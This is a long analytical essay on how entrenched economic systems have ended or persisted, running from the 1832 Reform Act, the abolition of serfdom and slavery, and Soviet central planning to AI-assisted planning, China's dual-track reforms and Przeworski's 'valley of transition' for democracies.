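Reform can weaken a movement by satisfying its most powerful members. In November 1831, an article in the radical newspaper *Poor Man's Guardian* (reproduced in Osborne) compared the Reform Bill to the scheme of a rich man who owes twenty people a sovereign each. He pays the five strongest and most influential, who represent the middle class, in full and asks them to keep away the other fifteen, who represent the workers. Fielding's *The 'Great' Reform Act of 1832* describes the Act's purpose in much the same way. After it passed, about 813,000 people could vote.

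The Act delayed further reform but didn't prevent it. Within a few years, workers formed the Chartist movement to demand the vote for all men. In 1867 Parliament gave the vote to many working-class men, who became the majority of voters in every urban constituency.

Economic concessions can also delay political change for a long time. Acemoglu and Robinson cite South Korea and Taiwan, whose governments redistributed land around 1950 because they feared communism. South Korea's reform covered about half of its farmland. Farmers who owned land had less reason to revolt, and both countries remained dictatorships for most of the next four decades. Ova similarly argues that mortgages and pensions give people more to lose in an upheaval.

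An elite that pays transfers can stop them later, whereas people who have gained the vote can use it to ask for more. If Acemoglu and Robinson are right that transfers are enough to prevent revolution when the threat of it is frequent, a well-organised movement may win a better standard of living and still have little say over the rules.

Germany's socialist movement survived attempts to weaken it, but turned from revolution towards reform. Bismarck banned socialist organisations and introduced social insurance, hoping to win workers over to the state. The socialists' share of the vote still rose from under 8 per cent in 1878 to about 35 per cent in 1912. When the monarchy fell in 1918, their leaders came to power with a better chance of replacing the profit-based economy than any earlier German government. They introduced an eight-hour day and votes for women, sent troops against the revolutionaries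 to their left, and kept most firms in private hands. Social insurance may have helped persuade them that reform worked, but so may decades of running unions and sitting in parliament. They had also seen the revolution in Russia.

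## How serfdom and slavery ended

Reforms have mostly left private ownership in place, but people have ended two older systems, serfdom and slavery, that lords and slave owners had strong reasons to defend. Under serfdom, peasants owed a lord labour, produce or money and couldn't leave his land without permission. Under slavery, an owner could also sell people outright. The end of either counts as system change because it replaced the rules on how lords or slave owners obtained labour.

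### Why landowners wanted serfs

Domar (1969), in *The Causes of Slavery*, argued that free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work can never all exist together. If a family can grow 100 bushels of grain a year on land that anyone may take, a landowner has to offer the family at least 100 bushels to work for him, which leaves him with nothing. If the government gives all the land to landowners, they still have to compete for workers, so wages stay close to 100 bushels as long as land is plentiful. But if the government forbids peasants to leave, and a family can survive on 50 bushels, the landowner can take the other 50.

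Domar based this idea on Russia, where peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a hundred years later. The tsars needed large armies and couldn't pay for them out of taxes, so they gave their soldiers estates. Then Russia conquered the Volga region, and peasants left the old estates for its better soil. The soldiers pressed the government to stop them, and it gradually took away the peasants' right to move. In Russian novels of the early nineteenth century, a landowner's standing still depended on how many male peasants he owned, and novelists seldom mentioned how much land he had.

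Owners may keep slaves or serfs even when freeing them would make the country richer. Suppose a slave produces 80 a year and costs 30 to keep, while a free worker produces 100 and earns 70. Freeing the slave adds 20 to output, but the owner's profit falls from 50 to 30, so he keeps the slave. If population growth pushes the free wage down to 35, the owner earns 65 from a free worker and no longer needs slavery. This fits western Europe around 1300, when serfdom was declining and many peasants had too little land to live on.

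### One plague, two outcomes

The Black Death of 1347–51 made labour scarce again, so on Domar's argument serfdom should have returned to the west. Lords in England tried to revive it by charging peasants heavy fees for permission to leave, and Parliament capped wages. These efforts had failed by 1400, and over the next century peasants ended serfdom by running away and refusing to pay. The population also fell east of the river Elbe, in Prussia and Poland, but lords there gradually made serfs of peasants who had been among the freest in Europe.

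Domar admitted that his theory didn't explain England. VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion* describes an almost opposite theory from the historian M. M. Postan, which explains England but not Poland. Postan had argued that a shortage of people freed the peasants because empty farms gave them somewhere to go.

In his 1976 essay *Agrarian class structure and economic development in pre-industrial Europe*, the historian Robert Brenner concluded that population couldn't have decided whether serfdom ended. When workers are scarce, peasants can demand better terms, but lords also have more reason to stop them from leaving. Brenner thought the outcome depended on which side was stronger.

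He traced the difference largely to how well villages were organised. Peasants in western Germany had long managed shared pasture together, and had made their lords sign charters that fixed the village's rights. In many places they elected their own magistrates. In the east, lords had planned the villages when they settled the region, and a lord's agent often still ran them. In Catalonia the struggle became a war. Landlords passed laws to stop peasants from leaving, and the peasants raised armies. In 1486 the peasants won their freedom and the abandoned farms they had taken over.

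Brenner's explanation is circular if the only evidence that peasants were strong is that they won. The village charters help because they are separate evidence of organisation. East Prussia fits the explanation less well. One district there had unusually strong peasant communities and in 1525 became the centre of the region's only large revolt, as Brenner would expect, but the peasants lost.

*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky 2011) puts both effects of scarcity into one model. An employer can spend money on "guns", which stand for guards, friendly courts and anything else that leaves a worker worse off for refusing a job. He gets effort by paying the worker when the work succeeds. An employer who wants more effort has to pay more often, so he saves more by using force to keep the payments low, and therefore uses more of it.

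When labour becomes scarce, total output falls and its price rises. Each worker's effort is then worth more to the employer, which gives him more reason to use force. But a worker who escapes can also earn more elsewhere, so the employer has to pay more each time the work succeeds. He therefore asks for less effort and gains less from force. Coercion increases only if the value of a worker's output rises by more than the value of leaving.

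Suppose a worker's output is worth 100 before the plague and leaving is worth 40 to him, a gap of 60. If the plague raises these values to 130 and 90, the gap shrinks to 40 and coercion declines. If it instead raises them to 150 and 60, the gap grows to 90 and coercion increases. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that western Europe resembled the first case. In the east, western demand for grain kept the value of output high, while towns were too few and weak to offer peasants much of an alternative.

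Brenner doubted that towns mattered so much. Townspeople made up more than a tenth of the population in only a few regions, and guilds kept most newcomers out of the better trades. Runaways could also go to another lord who had empty farms, but only if lords didn't cooperate with each other. Domar thought English landowners were probably divided, because those who had lost the most tenants gained from free movement. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model doesn't explain how landowners got the state to help them, so it is more useful for understanding what lords wanted than whether they could get it.

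Klein and Ogilvie's *Was Domar Right?* is the best statistical test of Domar's argument. It studied 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia in 1757 and found that lords generally demanded more forced labour where workers were scarcer relative to land. This supports Domar, but lords in all these villages already had the power to coerce, so the result does not explain why lords had that power in Bohemia and had lost it in England.

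After serfdom ended in England, landlords kept control of much of the land and leased it in large farms to tenants who hired workers for wages. Brenner considers this the start of capitalist farming. In eastern Europe, serfdom lasted until governments abolished it, often after a military defeat. Prussia did so in 1807, a year after Napoleon defeated its army, and Russia in 1861, after losing the Crimean War. The Russian government paid landlords for the land that former serfs received, then charged the former serfs for it over decades.

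### Whether British slavery was already failing

Slavery in the British Caribbean is an important test of whether political action can end a profitable system. The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that slavery there had stopped being profitable. In his account, American independence began a permanent decline in the islands, whose planters exhausted their soil, fell into debt and grew more sugar than their protected market could absorb. He concluded that Britain abolished slavery because it no longer needed it.

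Drescher challenged this in *Econocide* (1977), whose title means economic suicide. The historian David Brion Davis set out Drescher's evidence in The New York Review of Books. British trade with the West Indies grew sharply in the last two decades of the eighteenth century, and its share of all British trade peaked early in the nineteenth. When Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, Britain led the world in plantation production and had just conquered more land suited to it. Davis thought this undercut a vital part of Williams's argument, but he added that Drescher hadn't explained why so many people at the time believed the islands were in decline.

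Drescher's case is stronger for the ban on the slave trade in 1807 than for emancipation in 1833. Deaths exceeded births among enslaved people in most Caribbean colonies, and after the ban planters could no longer replace them with captives from Africa. By 1834 the enslaved population had fallen by about 11 per cent in Jamaica and 25 per cent in the newer sugar colonies, though the British colonies still exported more sugar than Cuba and Brazil combined. If slavery was worth less to Britain by 1833, the 1807 ban was much of the reason.

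Nearly 1.5 million people signed petitions for emancipation in 1833, more than 250 for every one who signed against it. One petition, almost half a mile long, carried the names of 187,000 women. Few of the signatories could vote or stood to gain financially. Parliament didn't always do what petitioners wanted, and a few years earlier it had ignored a mass campaign against equal rights for Catholics. But by 1833 the Reform Act had removed many of the planters' allies from the Commons, and a major revolt in Jamaica had made it look dangerous to keep slavery.

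Opposing slavery also suited the way most rich people in Britain now made their money. The historian David Eltis argued that employers had come to prefer workers who earned wages and spent them on goods. A mill owner could sign a petition against slavery without questioning his right to his own property, although his mill probably spun cotton picked by American slaves.

### Revolution, purchase and war

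| Place | How slavery ended | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Haiti | Revolution from 1791, independence in 1804 | In 1825 France demanded 150 million francs from Haiti, mainly for former colonists |
| British Empire | Act of Parliament in 1833 | The British government paid owners £20 million |
| United States | Civil war, 1861–65 | Southern owners got nothing, except in Washington, D.C. |

In the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, enslaved people made up about nine-tenths of the population. They revolted in 1791, forced France to accept abolition, and defeated the army that Napoleon sent in 1802. An essay on the American history site Bunk calls this the revolution that led to abolition. The revolution frightened slaveowners elsewhere, but planters in Cuba and Brazil also expanded production to fill the gap it left in the market.

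Haiti's first rulers tried to keep the plantations going with forced labour. Many people left to farm small plots instead, as Domar's argument predicts when workers can get land. France refused to recognise the country until it agreed to pay for the colonists' losses, so the people who had freed themselves, and their descendants, compensated their former owners. France later reduced the sum to 90 million francs, but the debt burdened Haiti for generations.

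Britain's £20 million in compensation to slave owners came to about 40 per cent of the government's annual income, or 5 per cent of the country's output, and roughly £25 for each person freed. *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835-43* (Anson and Bennett, 2022) describes the payment as part of the compromise that helped to secure abolition. The Treasury says taxpayers finished paying off the resulting debt only in 2015, according to the campaign group Tax Justice Network (2020). The people who had been enslaved received nothing, and most had to keep working for their old owners without wages until 1838.

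The purchase avoided a war, but it didn't preserve the plantations' profits. Many freed people refused to work under the old conditions, and Britain brought in hundreds of thousands of Indian workers on fixed-term contracts to replace them.

Buying out slaveowners would have been far harder in the United States. *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2019) cites estimates that slaves there were worth about $2.7 billion in 1860. That was more than half of a year's output and, relative to the economy, at least ten times the British payment. Moderate abolitionists repeatedly proposed compensation, but slaveowners refused. Slave prices had doubled in the 1850s, so owners had little reason to think their investment was failing.

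The Civil War cost much more than buying the freedom of enslaved people would have. The economist Claudia Goldin argued that the North probably chose to fight because it underestimated the cost. She and Frank Lewis later estimated the direct costs to both sides at about $6.6 billion. More than 600,000 soldiers died. But price wasn't the only obstacle to a purchase. British slaveowners couldn't control the Parliament that ruled them, while American slaveowners governed their own states and raised an army when they lost a national election.

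### The South after slavery

Northern victory ended slavery but left the planters with most of their land. Southern states then tried to restrict free workers. Acemoglu and Robinson describe how Alabama passed laws in 1865 that punished people for "vagrancy", meaning not having a job, and barred planters from luring away each other's workers with better jobs. The Ku Klux Klan used terror to keep Black workers on the plantations. Southern states also spent little on Black children's schooling, partly to discourage them from moving away.

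Even so, free labour was a real change. Planters wanted to keep people working in supervised gangs, but the workers refused, and by the 1870s many were farming separate plots in return for a share of the crop. Ager and colleagues point out that planters had to offer better terms than under slavery because they couldn't completely stop workers from moving. The South's farm output per person fell by nearly 40 per cent in the 1860s, largely because the gangs had broken up.

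Slaves made up about half of the South's wealth before the war, and emancipation eliminated that wealth. Between 1860 and 1870, wealth fell by 38 per cent for the median white Southern household and by 75 per cent at the 90th percentile. To find out how much of this was due to the loss of slaves, Ager and colleagues used census records to compare families that had been equally rich in 1860 but had owned different numbers of slaves. They estimated that slaveowners had about 38 per cent less wealth in 1870 than comparable families without slaves.

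Slaveowners' sons had almost entirely recovered from their families' losses by 1900, and the grandsons had fully caught up by 1940, according to the published version of the study (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2021). Marriage may have helped, because the sons tended to marry into other slaveowning families, often ones that had lost less. Sons from towns also recovered, so inheriting a plantation can't be the whole explanation.

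The 1900 census didn't record wealth, so Ager and colleagues estimated it from each man's occupation and where he lived. Two farmers in the same county could therefore look equally rich even if one owned ten times as much land. The families also recovered only relative to other Southerners. Compared with Northern families that had been equally rich in 1860, the sons still showed about a quarter of their fathers' losses in 1900.

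The South's low-wage farm system lasted until several changes undermined it at once. Black workers left for Northern cities in large numbers, especially from the 1940s. By the end of the 1950s, machines picked half the cotton in the main cotton states, so planters needed fewer of the workers they had tried hard to keep. The civil rights movement then won back the vote, which the Voting Rights Act of 1965 protected. Emancipation had ended slavery within a few years, but ending the planters' hold on Southern politics took another century and a second mass movement.

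### What could work in a rich democracy

Labour shortages still raise wages, and employers in rich democracies can't respond by tying workers to their jobs. But a worker who leaves one investor-owned firm for better pay usually joins another, whereas a peasant who ran away could escape serfdom altogether. Shortages would threaten the profit-based economy only if workers had alternatives to these firms, such as cooperatives, public employers or an income that didn't depend on a job.

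Of the causes that ended serfdom and slavery, a mass movement is the most applicable to ending profit-based economies, since most people in a rich democracy can vote and most of the Britons who petitioned against slavery couldn't. But agreement would be harder to reach. By 1833 the British public overwhelmingly thought it wrong to own people, and few of them had money at stake. There is no comparable consensus against owning companies, and millions of voters have their pensions invested in them.

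War is much less likely to end private ownership of firms than it was to end slavery. The American Civil War destroyed slavery because the slaveowners had formed a separate country and lost. Shareholders live among everyone else and have no territory to defend. A military defeat could still discredit a government and bring in new rulers, as in Russia in 1917, but few people would choose to end private ownership that way.

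A government could also buy out the owners of companies. America's listed companies are worth more than a year of the country's output, so the cost would be closer to what buying out American slaveowners would have cost in 1860 than to what Britain paid its slaveowners after 1833. But the government would receive the companies' profits, which could help pay interest on the debt, whereas the British government got nothing it could earn money from. Former owners would still be rich and could spend their money trying to reverse the purchase, although British slaveowners had the same opportunity and never got slavery restored.

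## How planned economies replaced markets and then gave way to them

Governments that ended slavery and serfdom mostly left other private property alone. In the twentieth century, communist governments took over nearly all firms and most farmland, and replaced market prices with instructions. Almost all of them have since returned to market prices or lost power. Their history is the main modern evidence on how a country leaves a profit-based economy and returns to one.

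### War, collapse and a disciplined party

The Bolsheviks, later the Communist Party, took power in Russia in November 1917, after three years of war had worn out the army and brought down the tsar. They won only about a quarter of the vote in that month's elections to a constituent assembly, and closed the assembly by force when it met in January. Their advantage was a disciplined organisation in the big cities when no rival controlled a reliable army.

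The Bolsheviks nationalised industry and seized grain during the Russian civil war. By 1921 large factories produced about a fifth of their pre-war output, and the government allowed some private trade again. Under its New Economic Policy, peasants paid a tax and sold the rest of their harvest freely, and small private businesses reopened. The economy was back to roughly its 1913 size by the late 1920s.

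The lasting change came in 1929, under Joseph Stalin. The state needed grain for the cities and for export, but paid so little that peasants held it back. Stalin's government forced peasants into collective farms instead of raising the price. It deported about 1.8 million people as *kulaks*, or rich peasants, in two years. Many peasants killed their animals rather than hand them over, and the country lost roughly half its horses and cattle. The state kept taking grain after poor harvests, and between five and eight million people died in the famine of the early 1930s, most of them in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and southern Russia.

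Some historians have argued that the Soviet Union couldn't have industrialised without collective farms. Allen (2001) tested this in *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy* by simulating the 1930s under different policies. He started with free farm markets and employers who hired only when it was profitable, then added Soviet policies one at a time. Capital outside farming was worth 136 billion roubles in 1928.

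| Policies in the simulation | Capital in 1939, billion roubles |
|---|---|
| Market economy with little investment in heavy industry | 163 |
| Much more steel and machinery goes into making steel and machinery | 259 |
| Firms also get output targets and easy credit | 318 |
| Peasants also have to join collective farms | 344 |

The last figure almost matches the actual one. Collectivisation added only 8 per cent, mostly by driving people off the land and into factories. This estimate depends on Allen's assumptions about how free peasants would have behaved, which nobody can check. But it would have to be several times too low for collectivisation to be the main cause of Soviet industrial growth.

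Communists elsewhere also came to power through war. In China, Yugoslavia and Vietnam they built their own armies while fighting foreign occupiers, and in most of eastern Europe the Soviet army put them in charge after 1945. China collectivised its farms in the 1950s, and the famine there in 1959–61 killed somewhere between 15 and 45 million people.

### Fast growth, then very little

Ofer, in *Economic Growth, Soviet*, gives the following average yearly growth rates, in per cent. They are mostly Western estimates.

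| Period | Output | Capital | Employment | Consumption per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1928–40 | 5.8 | 9.0 | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| 1940–50 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| 1950–60 | 5.2 | 9.5 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| 1960–70 | 4.9 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| 1970–80 | 2.5 | 7.4 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 1980–85 | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 1986–90 | 1.3 | no figure | 0.1 | 1.3 |

Nobody knows exactly how large the Soviet economy was. *Economic Growth and Slowdown* (Harrison, 2002) reports estimates of Soviet income per person in the late 1980s that run from 12 to 57 per cent of the American level. The slowdown in growth is much less disputed, and even the official statistics showed it.

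Economists have judged this record very differently. Allen finds that between 1928 and 1970 the Soviet Union outgrew every country that had started with a similar income, except Japan. But Easterly and Fischer (1995) find in *The Soviet Economic Decline* that Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world, given the country's investment and educated workforce. The blog Nintil reports that they put actual growth at 2.36 per cent a year and predicted growth at 4.7 per cent. The two studies cover different years and measure different things. An economy can grow quickly for decades when the government forces people to save, even if much of what they save is wasted.

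Soviet managers had little reason to innovate, which is the most common explanation for the slowdown. But they had just as little reason in the 1950s, so this can't explain the timing by itself. Easterly and Fischer blame a low elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily capital can replace labour. In the 1970s Soviet capital per worker was growing fast enough to double in twelve years, and a second lathe is of little use without a second person to run it. Allen blames bad investment decisions and the transfer of researchers to military work. Both accounts start from the fact that spare rural labour had run out.

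### Why firms hoarded and shops ran out

Soviet planners told each firm how much to produce, and usually based the target on what it had produced before. Suppose a factory could make 120 tonnes and had a target of 100. If it made 120, the manager would get praise and a bonus, but the next year's target would be 120. A sensible manager would make 102 and hide the spare capacity. Harrison describes raising targets in this way as a tax on high productivity. Managers also hoarded materials and workers, which made future targets easier to meet.

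Targets also distorted what firms made. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained that factories with targets set in tonnes were making the heaviest chandeliers they could.

Loss-making firms got subsidies, and a persistent loss could even bring new investment. Such soft budget constraints arise partly because a rescue often makes sense at the time. Suppose a ministry has spent 60 million roubles on a plant that needs 60 million more and will be worth 80 million. The plant was a mistake, but finishing it is worth 20 million more than it costs. A manager who expects a rescue will understate the cost at the start. A small private lender may not have the second 60 million, so its threat to stop paying is easier to believe.

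Kornai used soft budgets to explain why planned economies always had shortages. A firm that can't go bankrupt has little reason to refuse any input, whatever the price. So all firms ask for more steel than they need, steel runs short, and the shortage gives them more reason to hoard. The economist Gérard Roland, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Janos Kornai and the soft budget constraint* (2021), credits Kornai with the first systematic account of how these economies really worked.

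In Allen's simulations, however, soft budgets raised growth in the 1930s. Millions of people had little useful work at the time, so a factory that hired them at a loss still added to the country's output. Once everyone had a job, a wasteful factory could expand only by taking workers from a better one.

Shoppers paid for low official prices with their time. If an hour is worth *v* to them, the state price is *s*, and the price that would balance supply and demand is *p*, the queue grows until the wait in hours is

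(*p* − *s*)/*v*.

For boots that would sell for 50 roubles but have a state price of 20, people who value an hour at 10 roubles will wait three hours. They give up 20 roubles, which the shop receives, and time worth 30 roubles, which nobody receives. Ova calls queues regressive, but his formula doesn't show that. A queue favours people with time to spare, such as pensioners, over people with money. The privileged in the Soviet Union were officials who could use special shops instead of queueing.

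Soviet leaders understood many of these problems. In 1965 the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, began to judge firms by sales and profit and promised them more stable targets. But his reform included no way to close firms that kept losing money, and firms still had to find other work for employees they no longer needed.

### The calculation debate

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises had predicted a deeper problem in 1920. Suppose a railway can run through a mountain or around it. The tunnel needs more labour and explosives, and the longer route needs more steel. An investor can compare the total cost of each route. Mises argued that without private owners who buy and sell capital goods, those goods have no real prices, so a planner can't tell which route wastes less.

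The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that a planning board could find the prices by trial and error. It would announce a price for steel, tell state firms to treat it as given, raise it if steel ran short and lower it if steel piled up. Friedrich Hayek answered in 1945 that the board would lack the facts it needed. One person knows of a lorry about to travel half empty, and another knows of stock that could cover a sudden shortage. Much of this knowledge would be out of date before it reached a ministry, and people can't put some of it into words.

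The debate is partly about computation and partly about knowledge, and computers have made the computation much easier. If a tonne of steel takes 0.2 tonnes of coal and a tonne of coal takes 0.1 tonnes of steel, delivering 100 tonnes of steel to customers requires producing about 102 tonnes of steel and 20 of coal. School algebra is enough for two goods, but Soviet planners handled about twelve million items a year. Ova thinks a realistic plan would have at least ten billion variables, because bread in Omsk in March counts as a different good from bread in Kyiv in June. On a machine that does a billion billion operations a second, an older standard method could take about three billion years to compute such a plan, while the best method now known in theory would take about six days.

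That still leaves out decisions that must be made in whole units, such as how many steel mills to build, and these can make an exact solution impractical. But markets don't find exact solutions either, as Ova concedes. Planners could also settle for a good approximation, so the computing objection is now weak.

The knowledge objection has lasted better. If a ministry gives out steel according to need, every manager will exaggerate their need, and the ministry can't tell who needs it most. If it makes managers give something up for each tonne, they will ask for less, but the ministry has then reintroduced a price. Ova concludes that planners can't learn true costs and wants unless people have limited budgets and must pay for what they take.

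He supports this with theorems showing that no set of rules can make people tell the truth while also meeting several other reasonable conditions. These theorems are weaker evidence against planning than they seem, and the simpler point about exaggeration is stronger. The theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite, for example, applies to any buyer and seller who bargain privately, so it limits markets too. It also assumes that people may refuse to take part, but a planner could compel them.

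American food banks are a small real example. Feeding America, a charity that distributes donated food, used to offer it to food banks in turn. In 2005 it began giving each one a budget of artificial money to bid with. The bids showed that food banks valued a pound of pasta far more than a pound of fresh vegetables, which many of them could get locally. Nobody owned the food for profit, but the bidding still revealed what each food bank needed. Ova's argument counts against planning without prices, but it largely doesn't apply to Lange's kind of socialism.

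### Whether AI could plan an economy

Some supporters of planning accept much of this. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020) proposes planning in physical quantities instead of money. It treats computation as a solved problem but calls the objection about knowledge "still very valid".

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) make the best case that AI could overcome central planners' lack of local knowledge. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, they argue that AI turns local know-how into data that a head office can copy. A shopkeeper once knew better than a distant executive which customers would want peppermint ice cream, but a large retailer's sales data may now predict this better. AI also lets a head office consider far more information at once.

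In their model, once local knowledge can be copied, central control is certain to be more efficient if

*λ* > (*N*/*K*)(1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

Here *λ* is how many times more a local manager's effort is worth when the head office coordinates everything. *N* is the number of managers, *K* is the number whose operations the head office can keep track of, and *α* is the share of that effort's value a manager could produce alone. With 100 cafés and an *α* of 0.2, a head office that can keep track of 50 needs coordination to multiply the value of effort by about 2.4. If AI lets it keep track of all 100, the multiple it needs falls to about 1.2.

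The model describes a company with branches, which is very different from a national economy. Walmart's head office decides what its stores will stock, but it buys from suppliers at market prices and loses money if it guesses wrong. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, doubts that the model supports sweeping conclusions about socialism. He adds that AI could equally give a café owner the forecasting skills of a head office, so that she no longer needs a head office.

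Ova objects that an AI planner would learn what people want from records of what they bought with limited money, and that those records would go out of date once planning replaced buying. A planner could avoid part of this problem by keeping shops. In 1993, Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell, long-standing advocates of computer planning, proposed that people spend labour credits on goods at prices that match demand to supply, while computers use the sales data to plan production.

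Costs would be harder to learn. Sensors can record how long a machine stands idle, which is better than asking its manager. They can't show what a workshop could do if it were reorganised, or whether a product that doesn't exist yet would sell. AI planning therefore looks more plausible for familiar goods made by settled methods, such as electricity, than for new products.

No one has tested computational planning on a real economy. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compared a planner and a market in simulated economies with 150 industries. The planner scored 0.10 on a scale of losses and the market scored 0.31. But the simulation had only 140 firms, and in one typical run about two-fifths of the industries had none. The planner also knew which inputs each industry needed, while the market firms didn't use that information. Fernández Salguero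 acknowledges these flaws and says the result doesn't show that planning is better.

### China's two sets of prices

China's leaders began to move away from central planning without deciding to abolish it. In 1978 they were following a ten-year plan centred on steel and chemicals, and Naughton (2022) dates the start of the reform era to that plan's failure. Villages began to let households farm their own plots and sell whatever they grew above a quota. Grain output rose by about a third in six years.

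China's government extended the idea to industry in the 1980s by giving the same product two prices. Suppose a steel mill has to deliver 100 tonnes to the state at 600 yuan each and can sell anything above that for 1,000. If an extra tonne costs 800 to make, the mill makes it, which it wouldn't do at the plan price. Factories that relied on cheap planned steel still get it, so few people have reason to resist the change. If the quota stays at 100 tonnes and output grows from that level by 10 per cent a year, the plan covers 39 per cent of output after ten years.

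The gap between the prices also encouraged corruption. An official who could get steel at 600 yuan a tonne could resell it at 1,000 and keep the difference, and anger at this profiteering fed the protests of 1989. In 1988 the leadership had announced that it would free most remaining prices, but it backed down after people panicked and emptied the shops. Boston Review's *How China Escaped Shock Therapy*, a review of a book by the economist Isabella Weber, describes how Chinese reformers debated and then rejected a sudden release of prices. By the mid-1990s the market set most prices anyway.

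The state then closed or sold thousands of smaller firms, putting tens of millions of people out of work. It kept many of the largest, which now seek profits. Many of these are listed on the stock market, but the party still appoints their top managers. Private companies' share of the value of the 100 largest listed firms rose from 8 per cent in 2010 to just over half in 2020. It had fallen below 40 per cent by mid-2023, according to Huang and Véron, and had barely recovered by 2026. China has replaced planning with market prices, but ownership has shifted to private investors only partly and unsteadily.

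### Faster exits, and what followed

*China's Economic Reforms* (Lin, Cai and Li, 1994) contrasts China's route with the "big bang", in which a government frees prices, stops inflation and privatises firms more or less together. Poland freed most prices in January 1990. Its measured output fell by nearly a fifth in two years but was back above its 1989 level by about 1996. Russia freed most prices in January 1992, and they rose about 26-fold within the year. Its output fell by around 40 per cent over the decade and didn't regain its old level until about 2007. Russian men's life expectancy fell by six years between 1990 and 1994.

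The deaths were real, but the recorded fall in output overstated the economic loss, because factories stopped making things nobody wanted and official statistics missed many new private businesses.

The speed of reform only partly explains which countries did well. Poland moved faster than Russia and recovered much sooner. Vietnam freed most of its prices in 1989 and kept growing. About 70 per cent of workers in China, and a similar share in Vietnam, were in farming when reform began, so new businesses could hire people without old factories having to close. Russia was already industrial, and its state and its main trading bloc had just collapsed. Its central bank also went on lending to failing firms, which let them keep spending more than they earned and kept inflation high. The prospect of joining the European Union encouraged Polish governments to build reliable courts and foreigners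 to invest.

Ova argues that socialist governments survived only if they brought back prices. He cites Russia in 1921, Yugoslavia, China and Vietnam, but only the last two fit well. Stalin abolished the Russian market after eight years, and the regime lasted another six decades. Yugoslavia, whose worker-run firms sold in markets, broke up at about the same time as the Soviet Union. North Korea's government has also survived, although informal markets have fed much of its population since the famine of the 1990s.

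### Whether Soviet officials let the system go

David Kotz and Fred Weir argued in *Revolution from Above* (1997) that the Soviet system ended because many of the people running it expected to do better under capitalism. An official who ran a factory couldn't sell it or leave it to his children, and could lose his flat and car along with his job. Private ownership would let him turn his control of the factory into wealth.

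There is good evidence that officials gained. The sociologists Olga Kryshtanovskaya and Stephen White found in 1996 that 61 per cent of Russia's new business elite had come from the Soviet ruling class. That doesn't prove they had planned it, since well-connected people tend to do well out of any upheaval. A small survey of the Moscow elite from June 1991, which Kotz and Weir cite, is more useful because it came before the collapse. About three-quarters of respondents favoured some form of capitalism.

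But the heads of the army and the security police attempted a coup that August to save the Soviet Union, so the elite was not united. Officials' hopes of wealth also did not cause the Baltic independence movements or the stagnation that led Mikhail Gorbachev to attempt reform. Chinese officials had similar hopes and grew rich while the party stayed in power. The theory explains why so few officials defended the old system in 1991 better than it explains why that system was in trouble.

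### How much of this applies to rich democracies

No rich, settled democracy has ever chosen central planning. Czechoslovakia came closest. It was industrial and had been a democracy between the wars, and its Communists won 38 per cent of the vote in a largely free election in 1946. They took full power two years later in a coup with Soviet backing. Six years of German occupation had already wrecked the old order. A party that wanted to do the same in today's Germany or Canada would face a loyal army, working courts and voters with much to lose.

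The Soviet Union's easy exit from central planning is also a poor guide to how a profit-based economy might end. Many Soviet managers stood to become owners when the system changed, but shareholders in a rich democracy would lose their ownership, so they have much the same reason to resist as the slaveowners did.

The famines happened under rulers who could seize food from starving villages and imprison anyone who reported it. Soft budgets are the more relevant warning for a democracy, because elected governments also rescue failing banks and carmakers. A government that owned most of the economy would have to decide whether to close each loss-making factory in the constituencies it needed to win.

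## Democratic attempts to change who owns capital

Communist governments took over firms without giving voters a real choice. Elected governments have also tried to move companies out of private ownership, usually slowly or with compensation, but none has ended the profit-based economy in a rich democracy. The political scientist Adam Przeworski studied two obstacles that help explain this. Voters may be worse off for several years before a new system benefits them, and in the meantime the government needs private firms to keep investing.

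### Losses before gains

In *Capitalism and Social Democracy* (1985), Przeworski argued that people who would be better off under socialism might still vote against it because their incomes would fall before they recovered, a dip he called the valley of transition. Incomes fall because owners who expect to lose their firms stop replacing machines and move their money elsewhere, and because new managers need time to learn. De Kadt, in *Review of: Capitalism and Social Democracy*, takes the book's main point to be that a socialist party limits its ability to bring about socialism once it decides to compete in elections.

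Suppose the average income is 100 and would stay there if nothing changed, but a better system would eventually raise it to 120.

| Year | Income under the old system | Income during and after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 92 |
| 2 | 100 | 84 |
| 3 | 100 | 84 |
| 4 | 100 | 92 |
| 5 | 100 | 104 |
| 6 | 100 | 112 |
| 7 and later | 100 | 120 |

Voters who look only four years ahead would reject the change, because they would earn 352 in total instead of 400. The gains don't outweigh the losses until the eighth year.

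If there is an election after the third year, voters who trust the forecast should keep the new system, since most of the losses have already happened. But they would also see an income of 84 if the new system didn't work. Suppose a failed system would leave income at 84, while going back to the old one would restore it to 100 at once. Voters who look four years ahead should then continue only if they are at least 70 per cent sure of the promised recovery. If they look eight years ahead, 54 per cent is enough.

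Poland went through a similar slump when it moved in the other direction, from planning to markets. In 1993, with output still below its 1989 level, hardship led voters to replace the government, and a party descended from the Communists won the most seats. That party kept the market economy, which survived because few Poles wanted the old system back. A rich country leaving the profit-based economy, by contrast, would probably have a large opposition party promising to restore it.

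Nobody knows how deep such a valley would be in a rich democracy. That depends on how the government carries out the change, and especially on how investors behave while they wait for it.

### Why governments depend on investors

Because private firms decide how much to invest, and voters blame the government when jobs disappear, some political theorists have concluded that every government has to protect profits, whatever its voters want. Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein tested this idea with a formal model in 1988, in an article that reappeared as *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (Przeworski, 2010). They found that it was wrong about taxes already in force but could be right about taxes that firms expect.

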